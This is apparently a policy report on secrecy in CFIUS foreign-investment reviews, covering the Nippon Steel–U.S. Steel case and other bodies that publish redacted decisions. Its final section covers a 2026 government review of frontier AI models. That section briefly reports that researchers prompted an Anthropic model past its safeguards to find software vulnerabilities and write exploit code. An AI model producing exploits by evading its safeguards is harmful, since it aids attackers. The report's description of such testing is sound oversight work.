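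The proposed entry requirements became public in February 2026, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026), and are not formally limited to particular countries. In CSIS's summary, an investor would need at least three cleared deals in the past three years and would have to expect to file again within twelve months. It would also need a clean record with the Committee for five years. Its ties to adversary countries would have to be limited, for example to an ownership interest of no more than 10 percent with no right to appoint directors.

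According to HSF Kramer's *Observations on the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026), members would still have to file whenever the law requires it, and membership would not guarantee any outcome. The statutory timetable would also stay the same, though a member's review might go faster in practice because the Committee would already have studied the buyer. Staff would still have to examine the American business in each deal, which is where the Defense Department's worries about Navy valves would arise, so the program would help members very little with conditions.

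Some investors who commented on the proposal doubted that this was worth the trouble. Pillsbury notes that the required paperwork goes well beyond that of a normal filing. Commenters suggested lower filing costs or a presumption that members' future deals carry less risk. A presumption would make outcomes much more predictable, since a member could count on it before signing, but the proposal doesn't include one.

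The Swedish firm could not join the program until it had won clearance three times within three years. US Treasury's *CFIUS Known Investor Frequently Asked Questions* describes the aim as greater efficiency for repeat filers. Those investors already know the most about how the Committee works. Newcomers might benefit indirectly if staff spent less time on familiar buyers and more on everyone else.

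The published criteria are more useful to newcomers than the program itself, because they give any reader a rough idea of what kind of owner the Committee finds reassuring. If a Chinese company held 12 percent of the Swedish firm, the firm's lawyers could see that the stake exceeded the proposed limit and might suggest reducing it before the firm bid for the valve maker. They would still have to warn the directors that the limit determines who may join the program, and that the Committee has never said what stake it would accept in an actual deal.

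## Secrecy, political influence and public trust

The valve maker's lawyers want to predict what the Committee will do, while workers at a company up for sale and voters near its plants are more likely to ask whether the government decided for proper reasons. Section 721 lets a President block a deal only to protect national security, but a President may have other motives.

Trust is what people believe about CFIUS, and trustworthiness is whether the way it decides deserves that belief. Accountability is whether anyone can check its decisions and correct the bad ones. When people can't see how a committee works, they may distrust an honest one or trust a dishonest one. The public has better grounds for its opinion if judges, auditors or members of Congress can find and expose bad decisions.

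Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel is the hardest case for both defenders and critics of the Committee's secrecy. Within six months, two Presidents applied the same law to the same buyer and found the same risk, but reached opposite results.

### An election-year review

In December 2023, Nippon Steel, Japan's largest steelmaker, agreed to buy U.S. Steel for about $14.1 billion. The United Steelworkers union opposed the sale. U.S. Steel is based in Pittsburgh, and Pennsylvania was a crucial state in the 2024 presidential election.

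The most detailed account of the review is *Petition for Review* (2025), which U.S. Steel and Nippon Steel filed when they later sued the government. It gives one side's version, but much of it consists of dated public statements that anyone can check. The companies write that they submitted their notice on March 11, 2024, and that the Committee opened its review on March 26. On March 14, before the review opened, President Biden announced that he opposed the sale. Boak (2024), in *Joe Biden does not support plans to sell U.S. Steel*, quotes his wish for strong American steel companies "powered by American steel workers." Biden gave no national security reason. Six days later, the union endorsed him for reelection.

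In April, Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen, who chaired CFIUS, said she accepted the President's view and added that he hadn't specifically called the deal a national security issue. Donald Trump, who was running against Biden, also vowed to block it.

The companies say the Committee named no security concern for the first five months. Then, on the Saturday of Labor Day weekend, it sent them a 17-page letter and gave them one business day to answer. While they were writing their reply, Biden told a rally in Pittsburgh that U.S. Steel would remain an American company.

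The public learned the Committee's reasons that week only because Reuters saw the letter. The Committee feared that the takeover could hurt the supply of steel for transportation, construction and agriculture (Alper, 2024, *US fears Nippon bid for US Steel could hit vital steel supplies*). It also thought that U.S. Steel would be less likely to seek import tariffs under a Japanese owner. The companies shared parts of their reply with reporters. The White House declined to comment and Treasury did not respond (Reuters, *US warned Nippon its US Steel bid poses a national security risk*).

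In a letter published by Global Business Alliance (2024), business groups soon complained to Yellen that the CFIUS process was being used for political ends. On September 17 the Committee let the companies refile, which moved the deadline past the election. But the companies said the negotiation over conditions that normally fills an investigation never began. Staff said they were in "listen mode" and had no authority to comment on a draft security agreement.

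### The prohibition and the lawsuit

On December 23, 2024, the Committee sent the case to the President because its members could not agree whether the proposed conditions were enough. The companies believe about two-thirds of the agencies, including Defense, State and Treasury, thought the conditions were enough. In its letter, as quoted by the companies, the Committee named one risk, that lower output at U.S. Steel could cause shortages in industries critical to national security. The Committee also acknowledged that the government doesn't directly buy the kind of steel U.S. Steel makes.

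Biden blocked the deal on January 3, 2025. His order, *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation* (Federal Register, 2025), contains the same two findings as the HieFo order and no facts about steel. He gave fuller reasons in a separate document, *Statement on the President's Order Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation* (Biden, 2025). There he called a domestically owned steel industry a national security priority because it supplies American infrastructure, carmakers and the defense industry. He also said that a committee of experts had determined that the purchase would create risks for national security and supply chains.

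Biden did not mention that the Committee had split over the conditions. Michigan Public (2025) reported the lack of consensus, along with a Washington Post story that some of his top advisers had urged him not to block the sale. The companies call his statement misleading. It may be literally true, since the members could have agreed that there was a risk but disagreed about whether conditions would remove it. But anyone who read only the statement would have thought that the experts supported the prohibition.

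The companies called it "a political decision" in a statement the same day (Nippon Steel, 2025) and sued three days later. They argued that Biden had made up his mind before the review began, that the Committee had skipped the analysis the law requires, and that the government had treated them worse than similar buyers. By attaching the Committee's letters to the lawsuit, they put more of the Committee's reasoning on record than the President had. A White House spokesperson, quoted by BusinessWorld, replied that Biden would never hesitate to protect the nation's security and supply chains.

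Fourteen former officials, including one who had run the Defense Department's CFIUS work, supported the companies in Wilk Auslander's *Brief of Former National Security and Law Enforcement Officials as Amicus Curiae* (2025). They wrote that in their experience of hundreds of cases, partisan concerns had never been part of CFIUS proceedings. For this case, however, they relied on the public record and the companies' filings.

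No judge ruled on any of this. The companies and the Justice Department agreed to end the case once the deal had closed, and the court dismissed it on June 30, 2025 (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2025).

### The second review and the golden share

On April 7, 2025, President Trump ordered the Committee to review the deal again, "de novo, confidentially," and to report each agency's position and reasons within 45 days (White House, *Review of Proposed United States Steel Corporation Acquisition*). The Committee reported on May 21, and two days later Trump announced on social media that he would allow a "planned partnership." McConnell (2025) wrote in *Nippon Steel/US Steel approval raises questions over politics, precedent and process* that the reversal had revived doubts about the consistency of the whole system.

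Trump's order of June 13 affirms both of Biden's findings and adds a third, that the companies could adequately reduce the threat by signing a security agreement. The agreement had to match a draft that the government had sent them that day. Trump did not publish the draft or explain how it would reduce the threat.

The public learned the terms piecemeal. According to Bloomberg's *Trump Says US Government Will Get ‘Golden Share’ in US Steel* (2025), Trump said at a White House event on June 12 that the government would get a "golden share," a special share with veto rights, and that it meant "total control." The next day's press release, attached to U.S. Steel's *Form 8-K* (2025), gave the size of the promised investment but listed only the subjects of the other commitments. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then listed several of the veto rights in a social media post, according to Fortune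 (2025). An anonymous source described the board to reporters.

The deal closed on June 18. Securities filings showed only afterwards that Donald Trump holds the veto by name while he is President, and that the Treasury and Commerce Departments hold it under any other president. The Associated Press' *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won’t have* (2025) reported that the White House insisted the share was not for Trump specifically. U.S. Steel said in June that the full agreement was still unpublished. In early July, Argus Media's *Nippon adopts terms for US Steel purchase* (2025) reported ten limits on the company, also disclosed in a securities filing.

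We can now partly answer whether the second agreement contained new protections. The table compares what the companies say they had offered by the end of 2024 with the terms that became public in 2025.

| Subject | Offer by December 2024 | Terms known in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| New investment | At least $2.7 billion | About $11 billion by 2028 |
| Cuts at American plants | Need CFIUS approval for ten years, or two years at one plant | Closing or idling a plant needs the golden shareholder's consent |
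| Board | Majority of US citizens, with three independent directors whom CFIUS approves | Majority of Americans, with one independent director whom the President appoints |
| Company name and Pittsburgh headquarters | No change | No change without the golden shareholder's consent |
| Trade cases | A committee independent of Nippon Steel oversees them | Some trade decisions need the golden shareholder's consent |

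The investment grew fourfold, which is directly relevant to the fear that output would fall. The companies' offer had already covered most of the other subjects, but the power to approve exceptions moved from the Committee to the President. David Plotinsky, who once led the Justice Department's foreign investment reviews, told S&P Global that it is "not normal" for the government to get shares in companies it reviews.

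The Trump administration soon used its golden share veto to stop U.S. Steel from ending production at Granite City, Illinois, Fortune reported. In September 2025 the company had told 800 workers there that production would stop in November, though it planned to keep paying them. In his *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (Trump, 2025), the President described himself as the holder of the share and appointed a Commerce Department lawyer to the board. He wrote that national security depends on the company's continued operation and its various American plants. He didn't explain what the country would lose if any particular plant closed, so people in Granite City can't tell whether he kept theirs open because the country needs its steel or to protect jobs.

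### The critics' argument

Critics think this uncertainty naturally results from keeping reasons secret. McCusker (2025), in *CFIUS Gone Wild*, observes that the public read very little about why Nippon Steel might be a threat and a great deal about the political advantage of blocking the deal. She argues that a committee that doesn't have to explain its decisions is easy to use for political gain.

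A President who blocks a deal signs the same two standard findings whether the decision came from an honest analysis or from wanting a union's endorsement. A reader who thought there was a 40 percent chance that politics decided the case should therefore still think so after reading the order. To learn more, she has to look at speeches, endorsements and election dates, and most of that evidence is about politics. As a result, even an honest decision will look suspicious if it comes in an election year and helps the President.

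Secrecy can also hurt officials who did nothing wrong. *A Tale of Two Statutes*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, describes the Committee's 2010 approval of the partial sale of Uranium One, a Canadian mining company with American holdings, to a Russian buyer. In 2016 Trump accused Hillary Clinton, who was Secretary of State when the sale was approved, of giving Russia a fifth of America's uranium. House Republicans opened an investigation a year later. The State Department was only one of nine voting members, but the Committee had published no explanation that Clinton could cite in her defense.

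### The argument for silence

Defenders of secrecy reply that it keeps politics out of reviews. Brower and Weigel describe a long-standing custom that political officials don't publicly prejudge cases under CFIUS review. An official who has publicly promised to stop a deal will find it hard to accept an analysis that clears it. If officials stay silent, Committee members can change their minds without embarrassment.

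Confidentiality may also protect career staff. A Defense Department analyst who thinks Nippon Steel is harmless can say so in a memo without fearing that a senator will name him at a rally. The former officials say they never saw partisan politics in a CFIUS case, which is some evidence that the custom worked, although people who ran a system may be inclined to think well of it.

The companies wanted more confidentiality in one respect. They complained that officials had discussed the review with the union, and that the head of Cleveland-Cliffs, a rival bidder, had boasted of assurances from the administration.

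Finally, defenders can point to oversight by Congress, though the accountability it provides is limited. In November 2024 the chair of a House oversight subcommittee and other members asked CFIUS to preserve its internal messages and its communications with the White House, the union and Cleveland-Cliffs. Such a request can discourage officials from destroying evidence, but any briefing would have come after the case was over and stayed confidential. Congress's willingness to ask hard questions may also depend on the President's party.

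### What the steel case supports

Nippon Steel's bid for U.S. Steel undermines the claim that secrecy keeps officials from prejudging a transaction. Section 721(c) protects the information companies file, and President Biden disclosed none of it when he opposed a deal that was already public. Officials stay silent about pending cases by custom, and in 2024 Biden and both candidates to succeed him broke that custom. Confidentiality kept the staff who knew the evidence from speaking publicly while the politicians continued to comment.

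The custom is still worth keeping, but it doesn't require silence after a decision. The Committee could follow the same practice as judges, who are expected not to comment on a case before they decide it and to explain their decision afterwards.

The argument that confidentiality protects staff is weaker in the steel case than in general. Publishing individual memos could expose analysts to attack, though the Committee could avoid that by publishing one explanation in its own name. In the steel case, the companies describe pressure from the staff's own superiors. Confidentiality doesn't protect against that, and it helped hide the problem until the companies sued.

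It is harder to say whether the prohibition was purely political. Biden had evidently taken a position before he saw any analysis, which is strong evidence of prejudgment, but a prejudged decision can still have a security basis. Domestic production for defense needs is among the factors the law lists for the Committee and the President to consider, and the Committee made an argument about production in its letters. Trump kept the finding of risk even though he had good reason to embarrass Biden. His decision offers only limited support for a security basis, however, because without a threat to national security he would have had no power under Section 721 to demand the golden share.

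The approval raises similar doubts. Extra investment could plausibly address a fear of steel shortages, but it is hard to see how a veto over the company's name would protect the steel supply. Trump had also opposed the deal as a candidate, so electoral motives could explain his opposition, his later approval, or neither.

The critics have the stronger argument on accountability. Neither President had to explain publicly why ten years of guaranteed production was not enough in January, or which of the new terms made the difference in June. The lawsuit might have forced an explanation of the January decision, but the June approval ended the case.

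Published reasons would have given other people something to test, though they would not have stopped a President from acting on political motives, since he could have signed a well-written pretext. The leak of the Committee's letter in September 2024 shows how such testing might work. AJOT, a transportation trade publication, set the Committee's points beside the companies' replies. Readers could see that the Committee had called Japan a critical ally, and that the companies dismissed this as lip service because, they said, it hadn't affected the analysis.

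### Whether explanations raise trust

People might trust the Committee more if it explained its decisions, or they might find more to dislike. De Fine Licht, Naurin, Esaiasson and colleagues (2014) studied a similar question in *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?* Participants read short fictional accounts of representatives making decisions in schools. The accounts differed in how open the process was, and the researchers measured how far participants accepted the procedure.

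Acceptance of a decision rose when representatives met behind closed doors but carefully justified the decision afterwards. Open meetings raised acceptance more than this only when the discussion came close to an ideal of reasoned debate. This suggests that CFIUS could gain some trust by publishing its reasons, even if its deliberations stay closed.

The result may not fully apply to security decisions. Readers can judge most reasons for a school decision from their own experience, but an explanation of a decision about a foreign buyer may omit the key fact because it came from an informant. A steelworker who expects to lose his job may also care much more about the outcome than a study participant reading about an imaginary school.

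The experiment also measured acceptance, which is closer to whether people trust an institution than to whether it deserves their trust. A careful justification might persuade people even if it were false. Researchers could test this with invented CFIUS cases. Some participants would see only the two standard findings, others a sound explanation with the secrets removed, and others an explanation that contradicts the known facts. If both explanations raised trust equally, ordinary readers would be a poor check on the Committee, and the value of publishing reasons would depend on the lawyers, reporters and rival companies who know enough to spot the contradiction.

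## How other bodies publish decisions based on secret material

Lawyers and reporters can spot contradictions only in published explanations. Treasury's argument for publishing none starts from the confidentiality of what companies file. At least four other bodies that base decisions on material they can't release still publish something about those decisions.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) approves government surveillance based on classified evidence. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) rules on taxpayers' private plans. British ministers review acquisitions under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, the closest British equivalent of Section 721. The US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission review mergers under antitrust law using confidential filings.

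| Body | What it publishes | What it removes | Usual delay | Who decides on removals | Does the text bind later cases? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISC | Opinions with a significant interpretation of law | Targets, techniques and other classified facts | Six to eight months, sometimes longer | Director of National Intelligence, with the Attorney General | Seldom |
| IRS | Private rulings and some internal legal advice | Names, identifying details, trade secrets, classified facts | About three months after notice to the taxpayer | IRS, with appeal to a court | No, and nobody may cite it as precedent |
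| British ministers | Notices of orders that block a deal or impose conditions, and annual statistics | Commercially harmful or security-sensitive details | Usually short | The minister | No |
| US antitrust agencies | Complaints and settlements | Confidential business information | None, since publication comes with the challenge | The agencies, then the judge | Complaints and settlements don't, but court rulings can |

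### Surveillance opinions

Judges on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) usually hear only from the government, and their opinions discuss active surveillance. In 2010 the Justice Department and the intelligence agencies began a voluntary effort to declassify important opinions, but by January 2013 they had released none. According to *Surveillance Court Orders Prove Hard to Declassify* (Aftergood, 2013), a senior official explained that removing the secret material left no intelligible text of any consequence.

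Congress made the review mandatory in the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, two years after Edward Snowden leaked details of American surveillance. Under the text on govinfo, the Director of National Intelligence must review every opinion that contains a significant interpretation of law and publish as much of it as practicable. The Director can withhold a whole opinion to protect national security, but must then publish a summary of the legal point, written by the Attorney General, with a statement that it is not part of the court's opinion. Since 2024, the review has had to be completed within 180 days.

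Readable opinions have come out since then, some under pressure from lawsuits. Schneier's *The Dangers of Secret Law* mentions 18 that the Justice Department released after the Electronic Frontier Foundation sued. The official was therefore too pessimistic about such opinions in general. He may still have been right about the ones he had in front of him, because Snowden's leaks and later official disclosures made public some facts that a censor in 2012 would have cut.

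A September 2024 opinion on Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act shows what a later party can learn. Section 702 lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant, and the agencies also pick up messages from Americans who write to those foreigners. In April 2024 Congress generally barred the FBI from searching this material solely for evidence of a crime, and the judge had to decide whether the ban covered messages collected under older authorizations.

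According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2025), the court held that the statutory ban applies only to material collected under authorizations that the government submitted in 2024 or later. But the FBI's own search rules applied the ban to all the material, and the court approved those rules.

Suppose FBI agents search a man's messages from 2022 solely to find evidence of tax fraud. His lawyer could learn from the opinion that the search broke the FBI's court-approved rules but not the new statutory ban. She could also see that his protection is fragile, because the FBI could ask the court to approve different rules without going back to Congress.

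The opinion would help her less on its other main question, whether the National Security Agency's procedures for vetting travelers were lawful. The court held that they were, and ODNI released the legal analysis. But many redactions cover facts about targets, techniques and technology that supported the court's conclusions. Without those facts, a lawyer would struggle to argue that her client's case was different.

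The public also learned that the court thought the FBI was getting better at following the search rules, and that the court credited this partly to a new requirement that the Justice Department audit every FBI search about an American. This could help a member of Congress decide whether to keep the audits. ODNI warns that releasing the redacted facts would help adversaries avoid detection, but its announcement doesn't identify any harm from opinions already released. Officials might not disclose such harm if they found it, so the omission is only weak evidence that publication has been safe.

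### Delay and the March 2026 opinion

ODNI released the FISA Court's September 2024 opinion in May 2025, and the next one, from March 2025, in September 2025. The opinion of March 17, 2026 is still secret. *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reports that the judge found serious problems in that opinion with tools that agencies use to filter their searches.

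Congress was debating whether to renew Section 702, so senators wanted the opinion quickly. *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*, from the Office of Senator Wyden, quotes a letter asking for it within 15 days. The deadline passed in mid-May, according to Demand Progress' *Trump Admin Misses Friday Deadline to Declassify Alarming FISA Court Opinion* (2026).

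Baratta puts the legal deadline at September 13, 180 days after the date of the opinion. The statute counts from the start of the review, so the government could have argued for a later date. But the senators' letter, which they must have sent by about May 1, described the review as already under way, so the 180 days had run out by early November at the latest. Laperruque (2026), in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, accused the administration of breaking the law to hide its misconduct. On November 24 the privacy group EPIC sued for the opinion.

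A deadline is weak if the text would embarrass the people who must meet it. ODNI says it checks that redactions don't conceal violations of law or prevent embarrassment, but that assurance means little when outsiders can't read the opinion. Older opinions are even harder to obtain. The ACLU reports that the government maintains the duty to publish doesn't cover rulings from before the 2015 Act. The Supreme Court later declined to consider whether the public has a First Amendment right to the surveillance court's opinions, according to Reason's *Secret Surveillance Warrants Remain Secret*.

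Boeglin and Taranto (2015), in *Stare Decisis and Secret Law*, argue that no secret opinion should bind later judges. Judges have more reason to write carefully if they expect critics to read their opinions, and a bad ruling is easier to correct once the public knows about it. They would therefore have the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) publish every binding opinion and choose whether to publish the rest. They think opinions by a single FISC judge, which make up nearly all the court's work, probably aren't binding, but opinions by the full court and the appeals court above it can be.

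A nonbinding opinion can still hurt someone who hasn't seen it. Schneier recounts that in 2014 the court refused to show a service provider earlier opinions that the government's lawyers had cited against the provider. A Defense Department official who drew on Tarrow's file would put the valve maker in a similar position, without having to cite the file.

### Tax rulings that nobody may cite

A company planning an unusual merger can ask the IRS, part of the Treasury, how it would tax the deal. Like most CFIUS notices, the request is voluntary, and it may describe plans that competitors would find useful. Yet the law has required the IRS to make its answers public since November 1976, according to Counsel Stack's *Public inspection of written determinations*.

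According to PolicyRisk's summary of the law, the IRS removes names, identifying details, trade secrets, classified information and anything else that a statute protects before publication. Under the IRS manual, staff replace any date that might identify the taxpayer with a symbol or a general period such as "within 60 days." If the deal hasn't closed, the company can ask the IRS to postpone publication for a limited time.

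The IRS can't use these deletions to withhold everything awkward. In *Anonymous v. Comm'r*, available on Midpage, an organization asked the Tax Court to keep a revocation letter and the examination report behind it from the public, or at least to withhold the part of the report about private inurement, meaning insiders' profit from a tax-exempt body. The court held that the statute allowed only the deletions it listed and didn't authorize removing that whole part. The regulation available on LegalFix also lets a person sue if the IRS fails to make the required deletions.

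Under the same regulation, nobody may use or cite these rulings as precedent, with a narrow exception for certain excise taxes. The IRS can therefore answer one company without committing itself to treat the next one the same way. Tax lawyers still read the rulings to predict the IRS's views, and a taxpayer who relied on one can point to it when contesting some penalties. CFIUS could publish decisions on the same terms. The Swedish firm couldn't hold the Committee to its treatment of Tarrow, but it would know before bidding that separate computer networks had once been enough.

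Tax rulings are the best test of Treasury's argument that publicity would deter voluntary filers, because companies request them knowing that a redacted version will be published. A researcher could compare the number of requests before and after November 1976, though other changes in tax law might also have affected it. The comparison with CFIUS is also imperfect, because the Committee's view of a deal often depends on who the buyer is, while a tax ruling seldom depends on who the taxpayer is.

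In 1999, Congress also exempted from publication the tax documents that most resemble mitigation agreements, called advance pricing agreements, and required an annual report on them instead. CFIUS has roughly the same arrangement now. In an advance pricing agreement, the IRS and a multinational company settle how the company will price sales between its own subsidiaries. They negotiate the terms around the details of one business, as Tarrow and the Defense Department did. The tax system is therefore a better precedent for publishing rulings than for publishing negotiated conditions.

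### British orders and American merger complaints

The British system is the most direct comparison, because ministers there review the same kinds of deals as CFIUS, also to protect national security. As in the US, some filings are mandatory and others voluntary, and the government doesn't normally announce unconditional clearances. But when a minister blocks a deal or imposes conditions, the law requires a public notice that names the companies and summarizes the order and the reasons for it. The minister may leave out details that would harm national security or someone's commercial interests.

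In November 2022 the British government ordered Nexperia, a Chinese-owned Dutch chipmaker, to sell at least 86 percent of Newport Wafer Fab, a factory in Wales. It gave two reasons in its notice: the site might return to making compound semiconductors, which could undermine British capabilities, and its location could give Nexperia access to expertise in a nearby cluster of chip companies.

A lawyer advising the next buyer of a chip factory could learn from the British notice to ask what the site might make in future as well as what it makes now, and which sensitive companies are nearby. She couldn't have learned either point from President Trump's order against HieFo, which also concerned a chip business. But the British notice doesn't explain why lesser conditions would have failed, so she couldn't tell whether a promise never to make compound semiconductors would have saved the deal.

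British notices also cover deals that went ahead with conditions, such as limits on access to sensitive information. If Tarrow were a British company, the valve maker's lawyers could look up its buyer, an outline of its conditions and a short statement of the risk. The government's annual reports also break down final orders by the origin of the investment, a kind of table the CFIUS report lacks.

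Companies still file voluntarily even though the British government names those in its hardest cases. In the year to March 2023, the first full reporting year, it received 866 notifications, 180 of them voluntary. Most of the companies that filed voluntarily had little to fear, because ministers issued only 15 final orders that year. We can't tell how many others chose not to file.

American merger law protects filings in almost the same way as Section 721(c), with an exception for administrative and judicial proceedings. When the antitrust agencies sue to stop a merger, they use that exception to publish a complaint that describes the market, the companies' rivals and the expected harm. A judge can keep particular business secrets under seal.

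The agencies also explain their settlements. If the Justice Department lets a merger proceed on condition that the companies sell some factories, it must file a public statement explaining the problem and how the sale should solve it. The valve maker's lawyers would like a similar statement about Tarrow's mitigation agreement. Companies that ask to end the waiting period early also accept publicity about the clearance, because the agencies must publish a notice when they grant such a request.

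Merger review is less useful for understanding voluntary filing, because companies must file once a deal is large enough. The antitrust agencies also have to persuade a judge, which gives them a reason to explain themselves that the Committee lacks. The government did explain the danger in the Jupiter case, where it too had to persuade a judge.

### Publishing rulings on jurisdiction

The most modest reform would keep security judgments secret but publish the Committee's rulings on whether it may review a deal. A late 2013 article on Security Debrief proposed releasing these rulings in redacted form. According to the article, government lawyers already used a database of past rulings to decide consistently whether an investment gave a foreigner control of an American business. That database was far larger than the set of examples in the regulations.

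Such a ruling often needs very few facts. It might state that a foreign investor bought 12 percent of a company's shares and the right to fill two of its seven board seats, and that the Committee did or didn't find control. Nobody could identify the company from that. Publishing these rulings could also save the Committee work, because lawyers would recognize more deals that fall outside its jurisdiction and wouldn't need to file them.

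Some jurisdictional rulings would be harder to disguise. Anyone who followed the chip industry would have recognized Magnachip's case, and lawyers had the most to learn from surprising rulings like this one. But the company had disclosed so much by the time the case ended that there was little left to hide.

Published rulings on jurisdiction would help the Swedish firm very little, because it needs to know how the Committee views foreign engineers working on Navy valves.

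### Borrowing from emergency powers law

*A Tale of Two Statutes* goes further and uses the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), under which the President imposes sanctions, as its model. The paper identifies safeguards at three stages. Before acting, the President must publicly declare a national emergency. While the measures last, the President must report to Congress on the actions and the reasons for them, with updates at least every six months. Afterwards, people whose property the government has frozen can challenge the freeze in court.

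CFIUS couldn't copy all of this. Until 1988 a President needed an emergency declaration to block a foreign purchase, and because a declaration amounted to a hostile act against the buyer's country, the power was little use. From 1975 to 1978 the Committee met six times and considered two deals. The article therefore proposes milder versions:

- The Committee would add examples of security threats to its regulations and publish selected analyses with confidential information removed.
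- It would tell Congress which considerations decided its cases, especially when it relied on the open-ended power to consider any "other factors" it thinks appropriate. It could do so in a combined list in the classified annual report.
- Companies could bring a due process claim even if their deal hadn't closed, and a neutral third party would decide which unclassified evidence they should see.

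Only the first of these would give the valve maker's lawyers anything to read. The second would help Congress notice if the Committee kept stretching its mandate, and it would be less likely to draw politicians into a pending case because it would come after the decisions. The third would mainly help companies in trouble, but its neutral reviewer is worth using for publication too, since the March 2026 surveillance opinion shows what can happen when the government alone decides what to release.

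Courts might not add much even if Congress gave them a larger role. The article describes how an appeals court found that the sanctions office had violated the due process rights of Al Haramain, an Islamic charity, but held that the violation was harmless. The article also accepts that full judicial review could force the Committee to reveal its security concerns to the buyers it worries about.

McCusker proposes that the Committee report to Congress and the public twice a year, with as much detail about each deal as security allows. More frequent reports would shorten the wait, which can now reach nineteen months. But each report would cover fewer deals, so readers could more easily guess which companies the figures described.

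### When a few facts identify a deal

Security Debrief opposed publishing the Committee's security decisions, even without names. Its example was a foreign purchase of a chemical plant 50 miles from downtown Chicago. The plant's location and type would make the decision useful to a lawyer working on a deal for a similar plant near St. Louis, but they could also allow a reader to identify the company.

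The test in IRS training material is whether a ruling would identify the taxpayer to the relevant "community." In its example of a steel company, the community is all steel producers and sometimes also the place where the company plans to build. For Tarrow, the community would be Navy suppliers, who know each other's products. They would recognize Tarrow in a decision about pump controllers in Navy docks even if the names were removed.

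The Committee could instead say of Tarrow's case that a privately owned company from an allied country bought an American supplier of equipment used at military sites, that the Committee worried engineers abroad could study drawings of those sites, and that it accepted separate networks, restricted access and a security officer as safeguards. The valve maker's lawyers wouldn't learn the type of equipment or the buyer's nationality, but they would still have the information they need most. If the result would have been different for a buyer owned by an allied state, the Committee could add a sentence explaining that without identifying anyone.

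Some readers might still guess which deal a decision came from. The Committee cleared only 15 of the notices filed in 2025 with a mitigation agreement, so a decision published the next year could have come from only a few deals. If the Committee published decisions in batches covering five years, each could have come from several times as many. Waiting would also make a correct guess less harmful. But lawyers would have to rely on older guidance, which is a bigger drawback for a new technology than for pumps and valves.

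A few decisions would be recognizable however the Committee wrote them. For those, it could follow the surveillance statute and publish a short summary of the general point, or publish nothing. The objection doesn't apply to prohibited deals, because the presidential orders already name the companies. Treasury could attach a paragraph of reasons to the next order, as British ministers do, and leave out anything that came from an informant.

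## Secrecy in the US review of frontier AI models since June 2026

Treasury also helps lead a newer review, which publishes less than CFIUS does. On June 2, 2026, President Trump told the Treasury Secretary, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Homeland Security Department's cyber agency to arrange for the government to examine the most powerful AI models before release. His order is public, but the rules officials wrote under it were still secret in November.

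### What Executive Order 14409 provides

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The NSA's director decides whether a model meets that threshold after consulting other officials.

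They also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. It lets a company ask whether a model it is developing is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its early release to "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The general public may wait longer.

The order makes the government's access subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements, which protect what a company hands over much as Section 721(c) protects a CFIUS filing. The order has no provision on whether the government should publish its decisions or reasons. It classifies the benchmarks but not the framework.

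Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in that section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This disclaimer does not affect the powers that agencies already have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, had agreed before this order to let a Commerce Department institute test their major models, and that those agreements didn't provide for public transparency either.

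### The export controls on Anthropic's models

Anthropic released two versions of one model on June 9. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of organizations for defensive security work. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, the company received a government letter forbidding access by any foreign national, including its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The shutdown came within ninety minutes, according to the *Complaint* (2026) that the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed when it later sued for records of the review.

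The government did not publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* explains that Commerce fairly often sends chip companies private "is-informed" letters, which tell one exporter that it needs a license for particular dealings. Such letters usually concern specific buyers, but this one covered every foreigner. Just Security had to infer from press reports that the legal basis was probably the Export Control Reform Act. Some of the letter's contents did become public, and HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* names a provision of that Act on interim controls for emerging technologies.

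Most of what the public knows about the reasons comes from Anthropic. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a way around Fable's safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published on June 30, gives a fuller account. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic repeated the tests and found that several weaker models, including competitors', could do the same.

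If that account is complete, the letter is hard to justify. But Anthropic had reason to play down the danger, and officials may have known something they couldn't put in a letter. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without the government's account.

The controls ended in stages. On June 26 the government approved access to Mythos for some US organizations. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new filter that, by the company's own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. On June 30, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that a license was "no longer required," in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable became available again the next day.

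A developer preparing a similar model would want to know what persuaded Commerce. It may have been the filter, the government's own tests, or the promises Anthropic published the same day, which included earlier access for officials and computing power for government research. Those promises somewhat resemble a CFIUS mitigation agreement, but Anthropic presents them partly as a continuation of existing work and doesn't call them conditions. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as a "fragile truce," and neither side has published terms.

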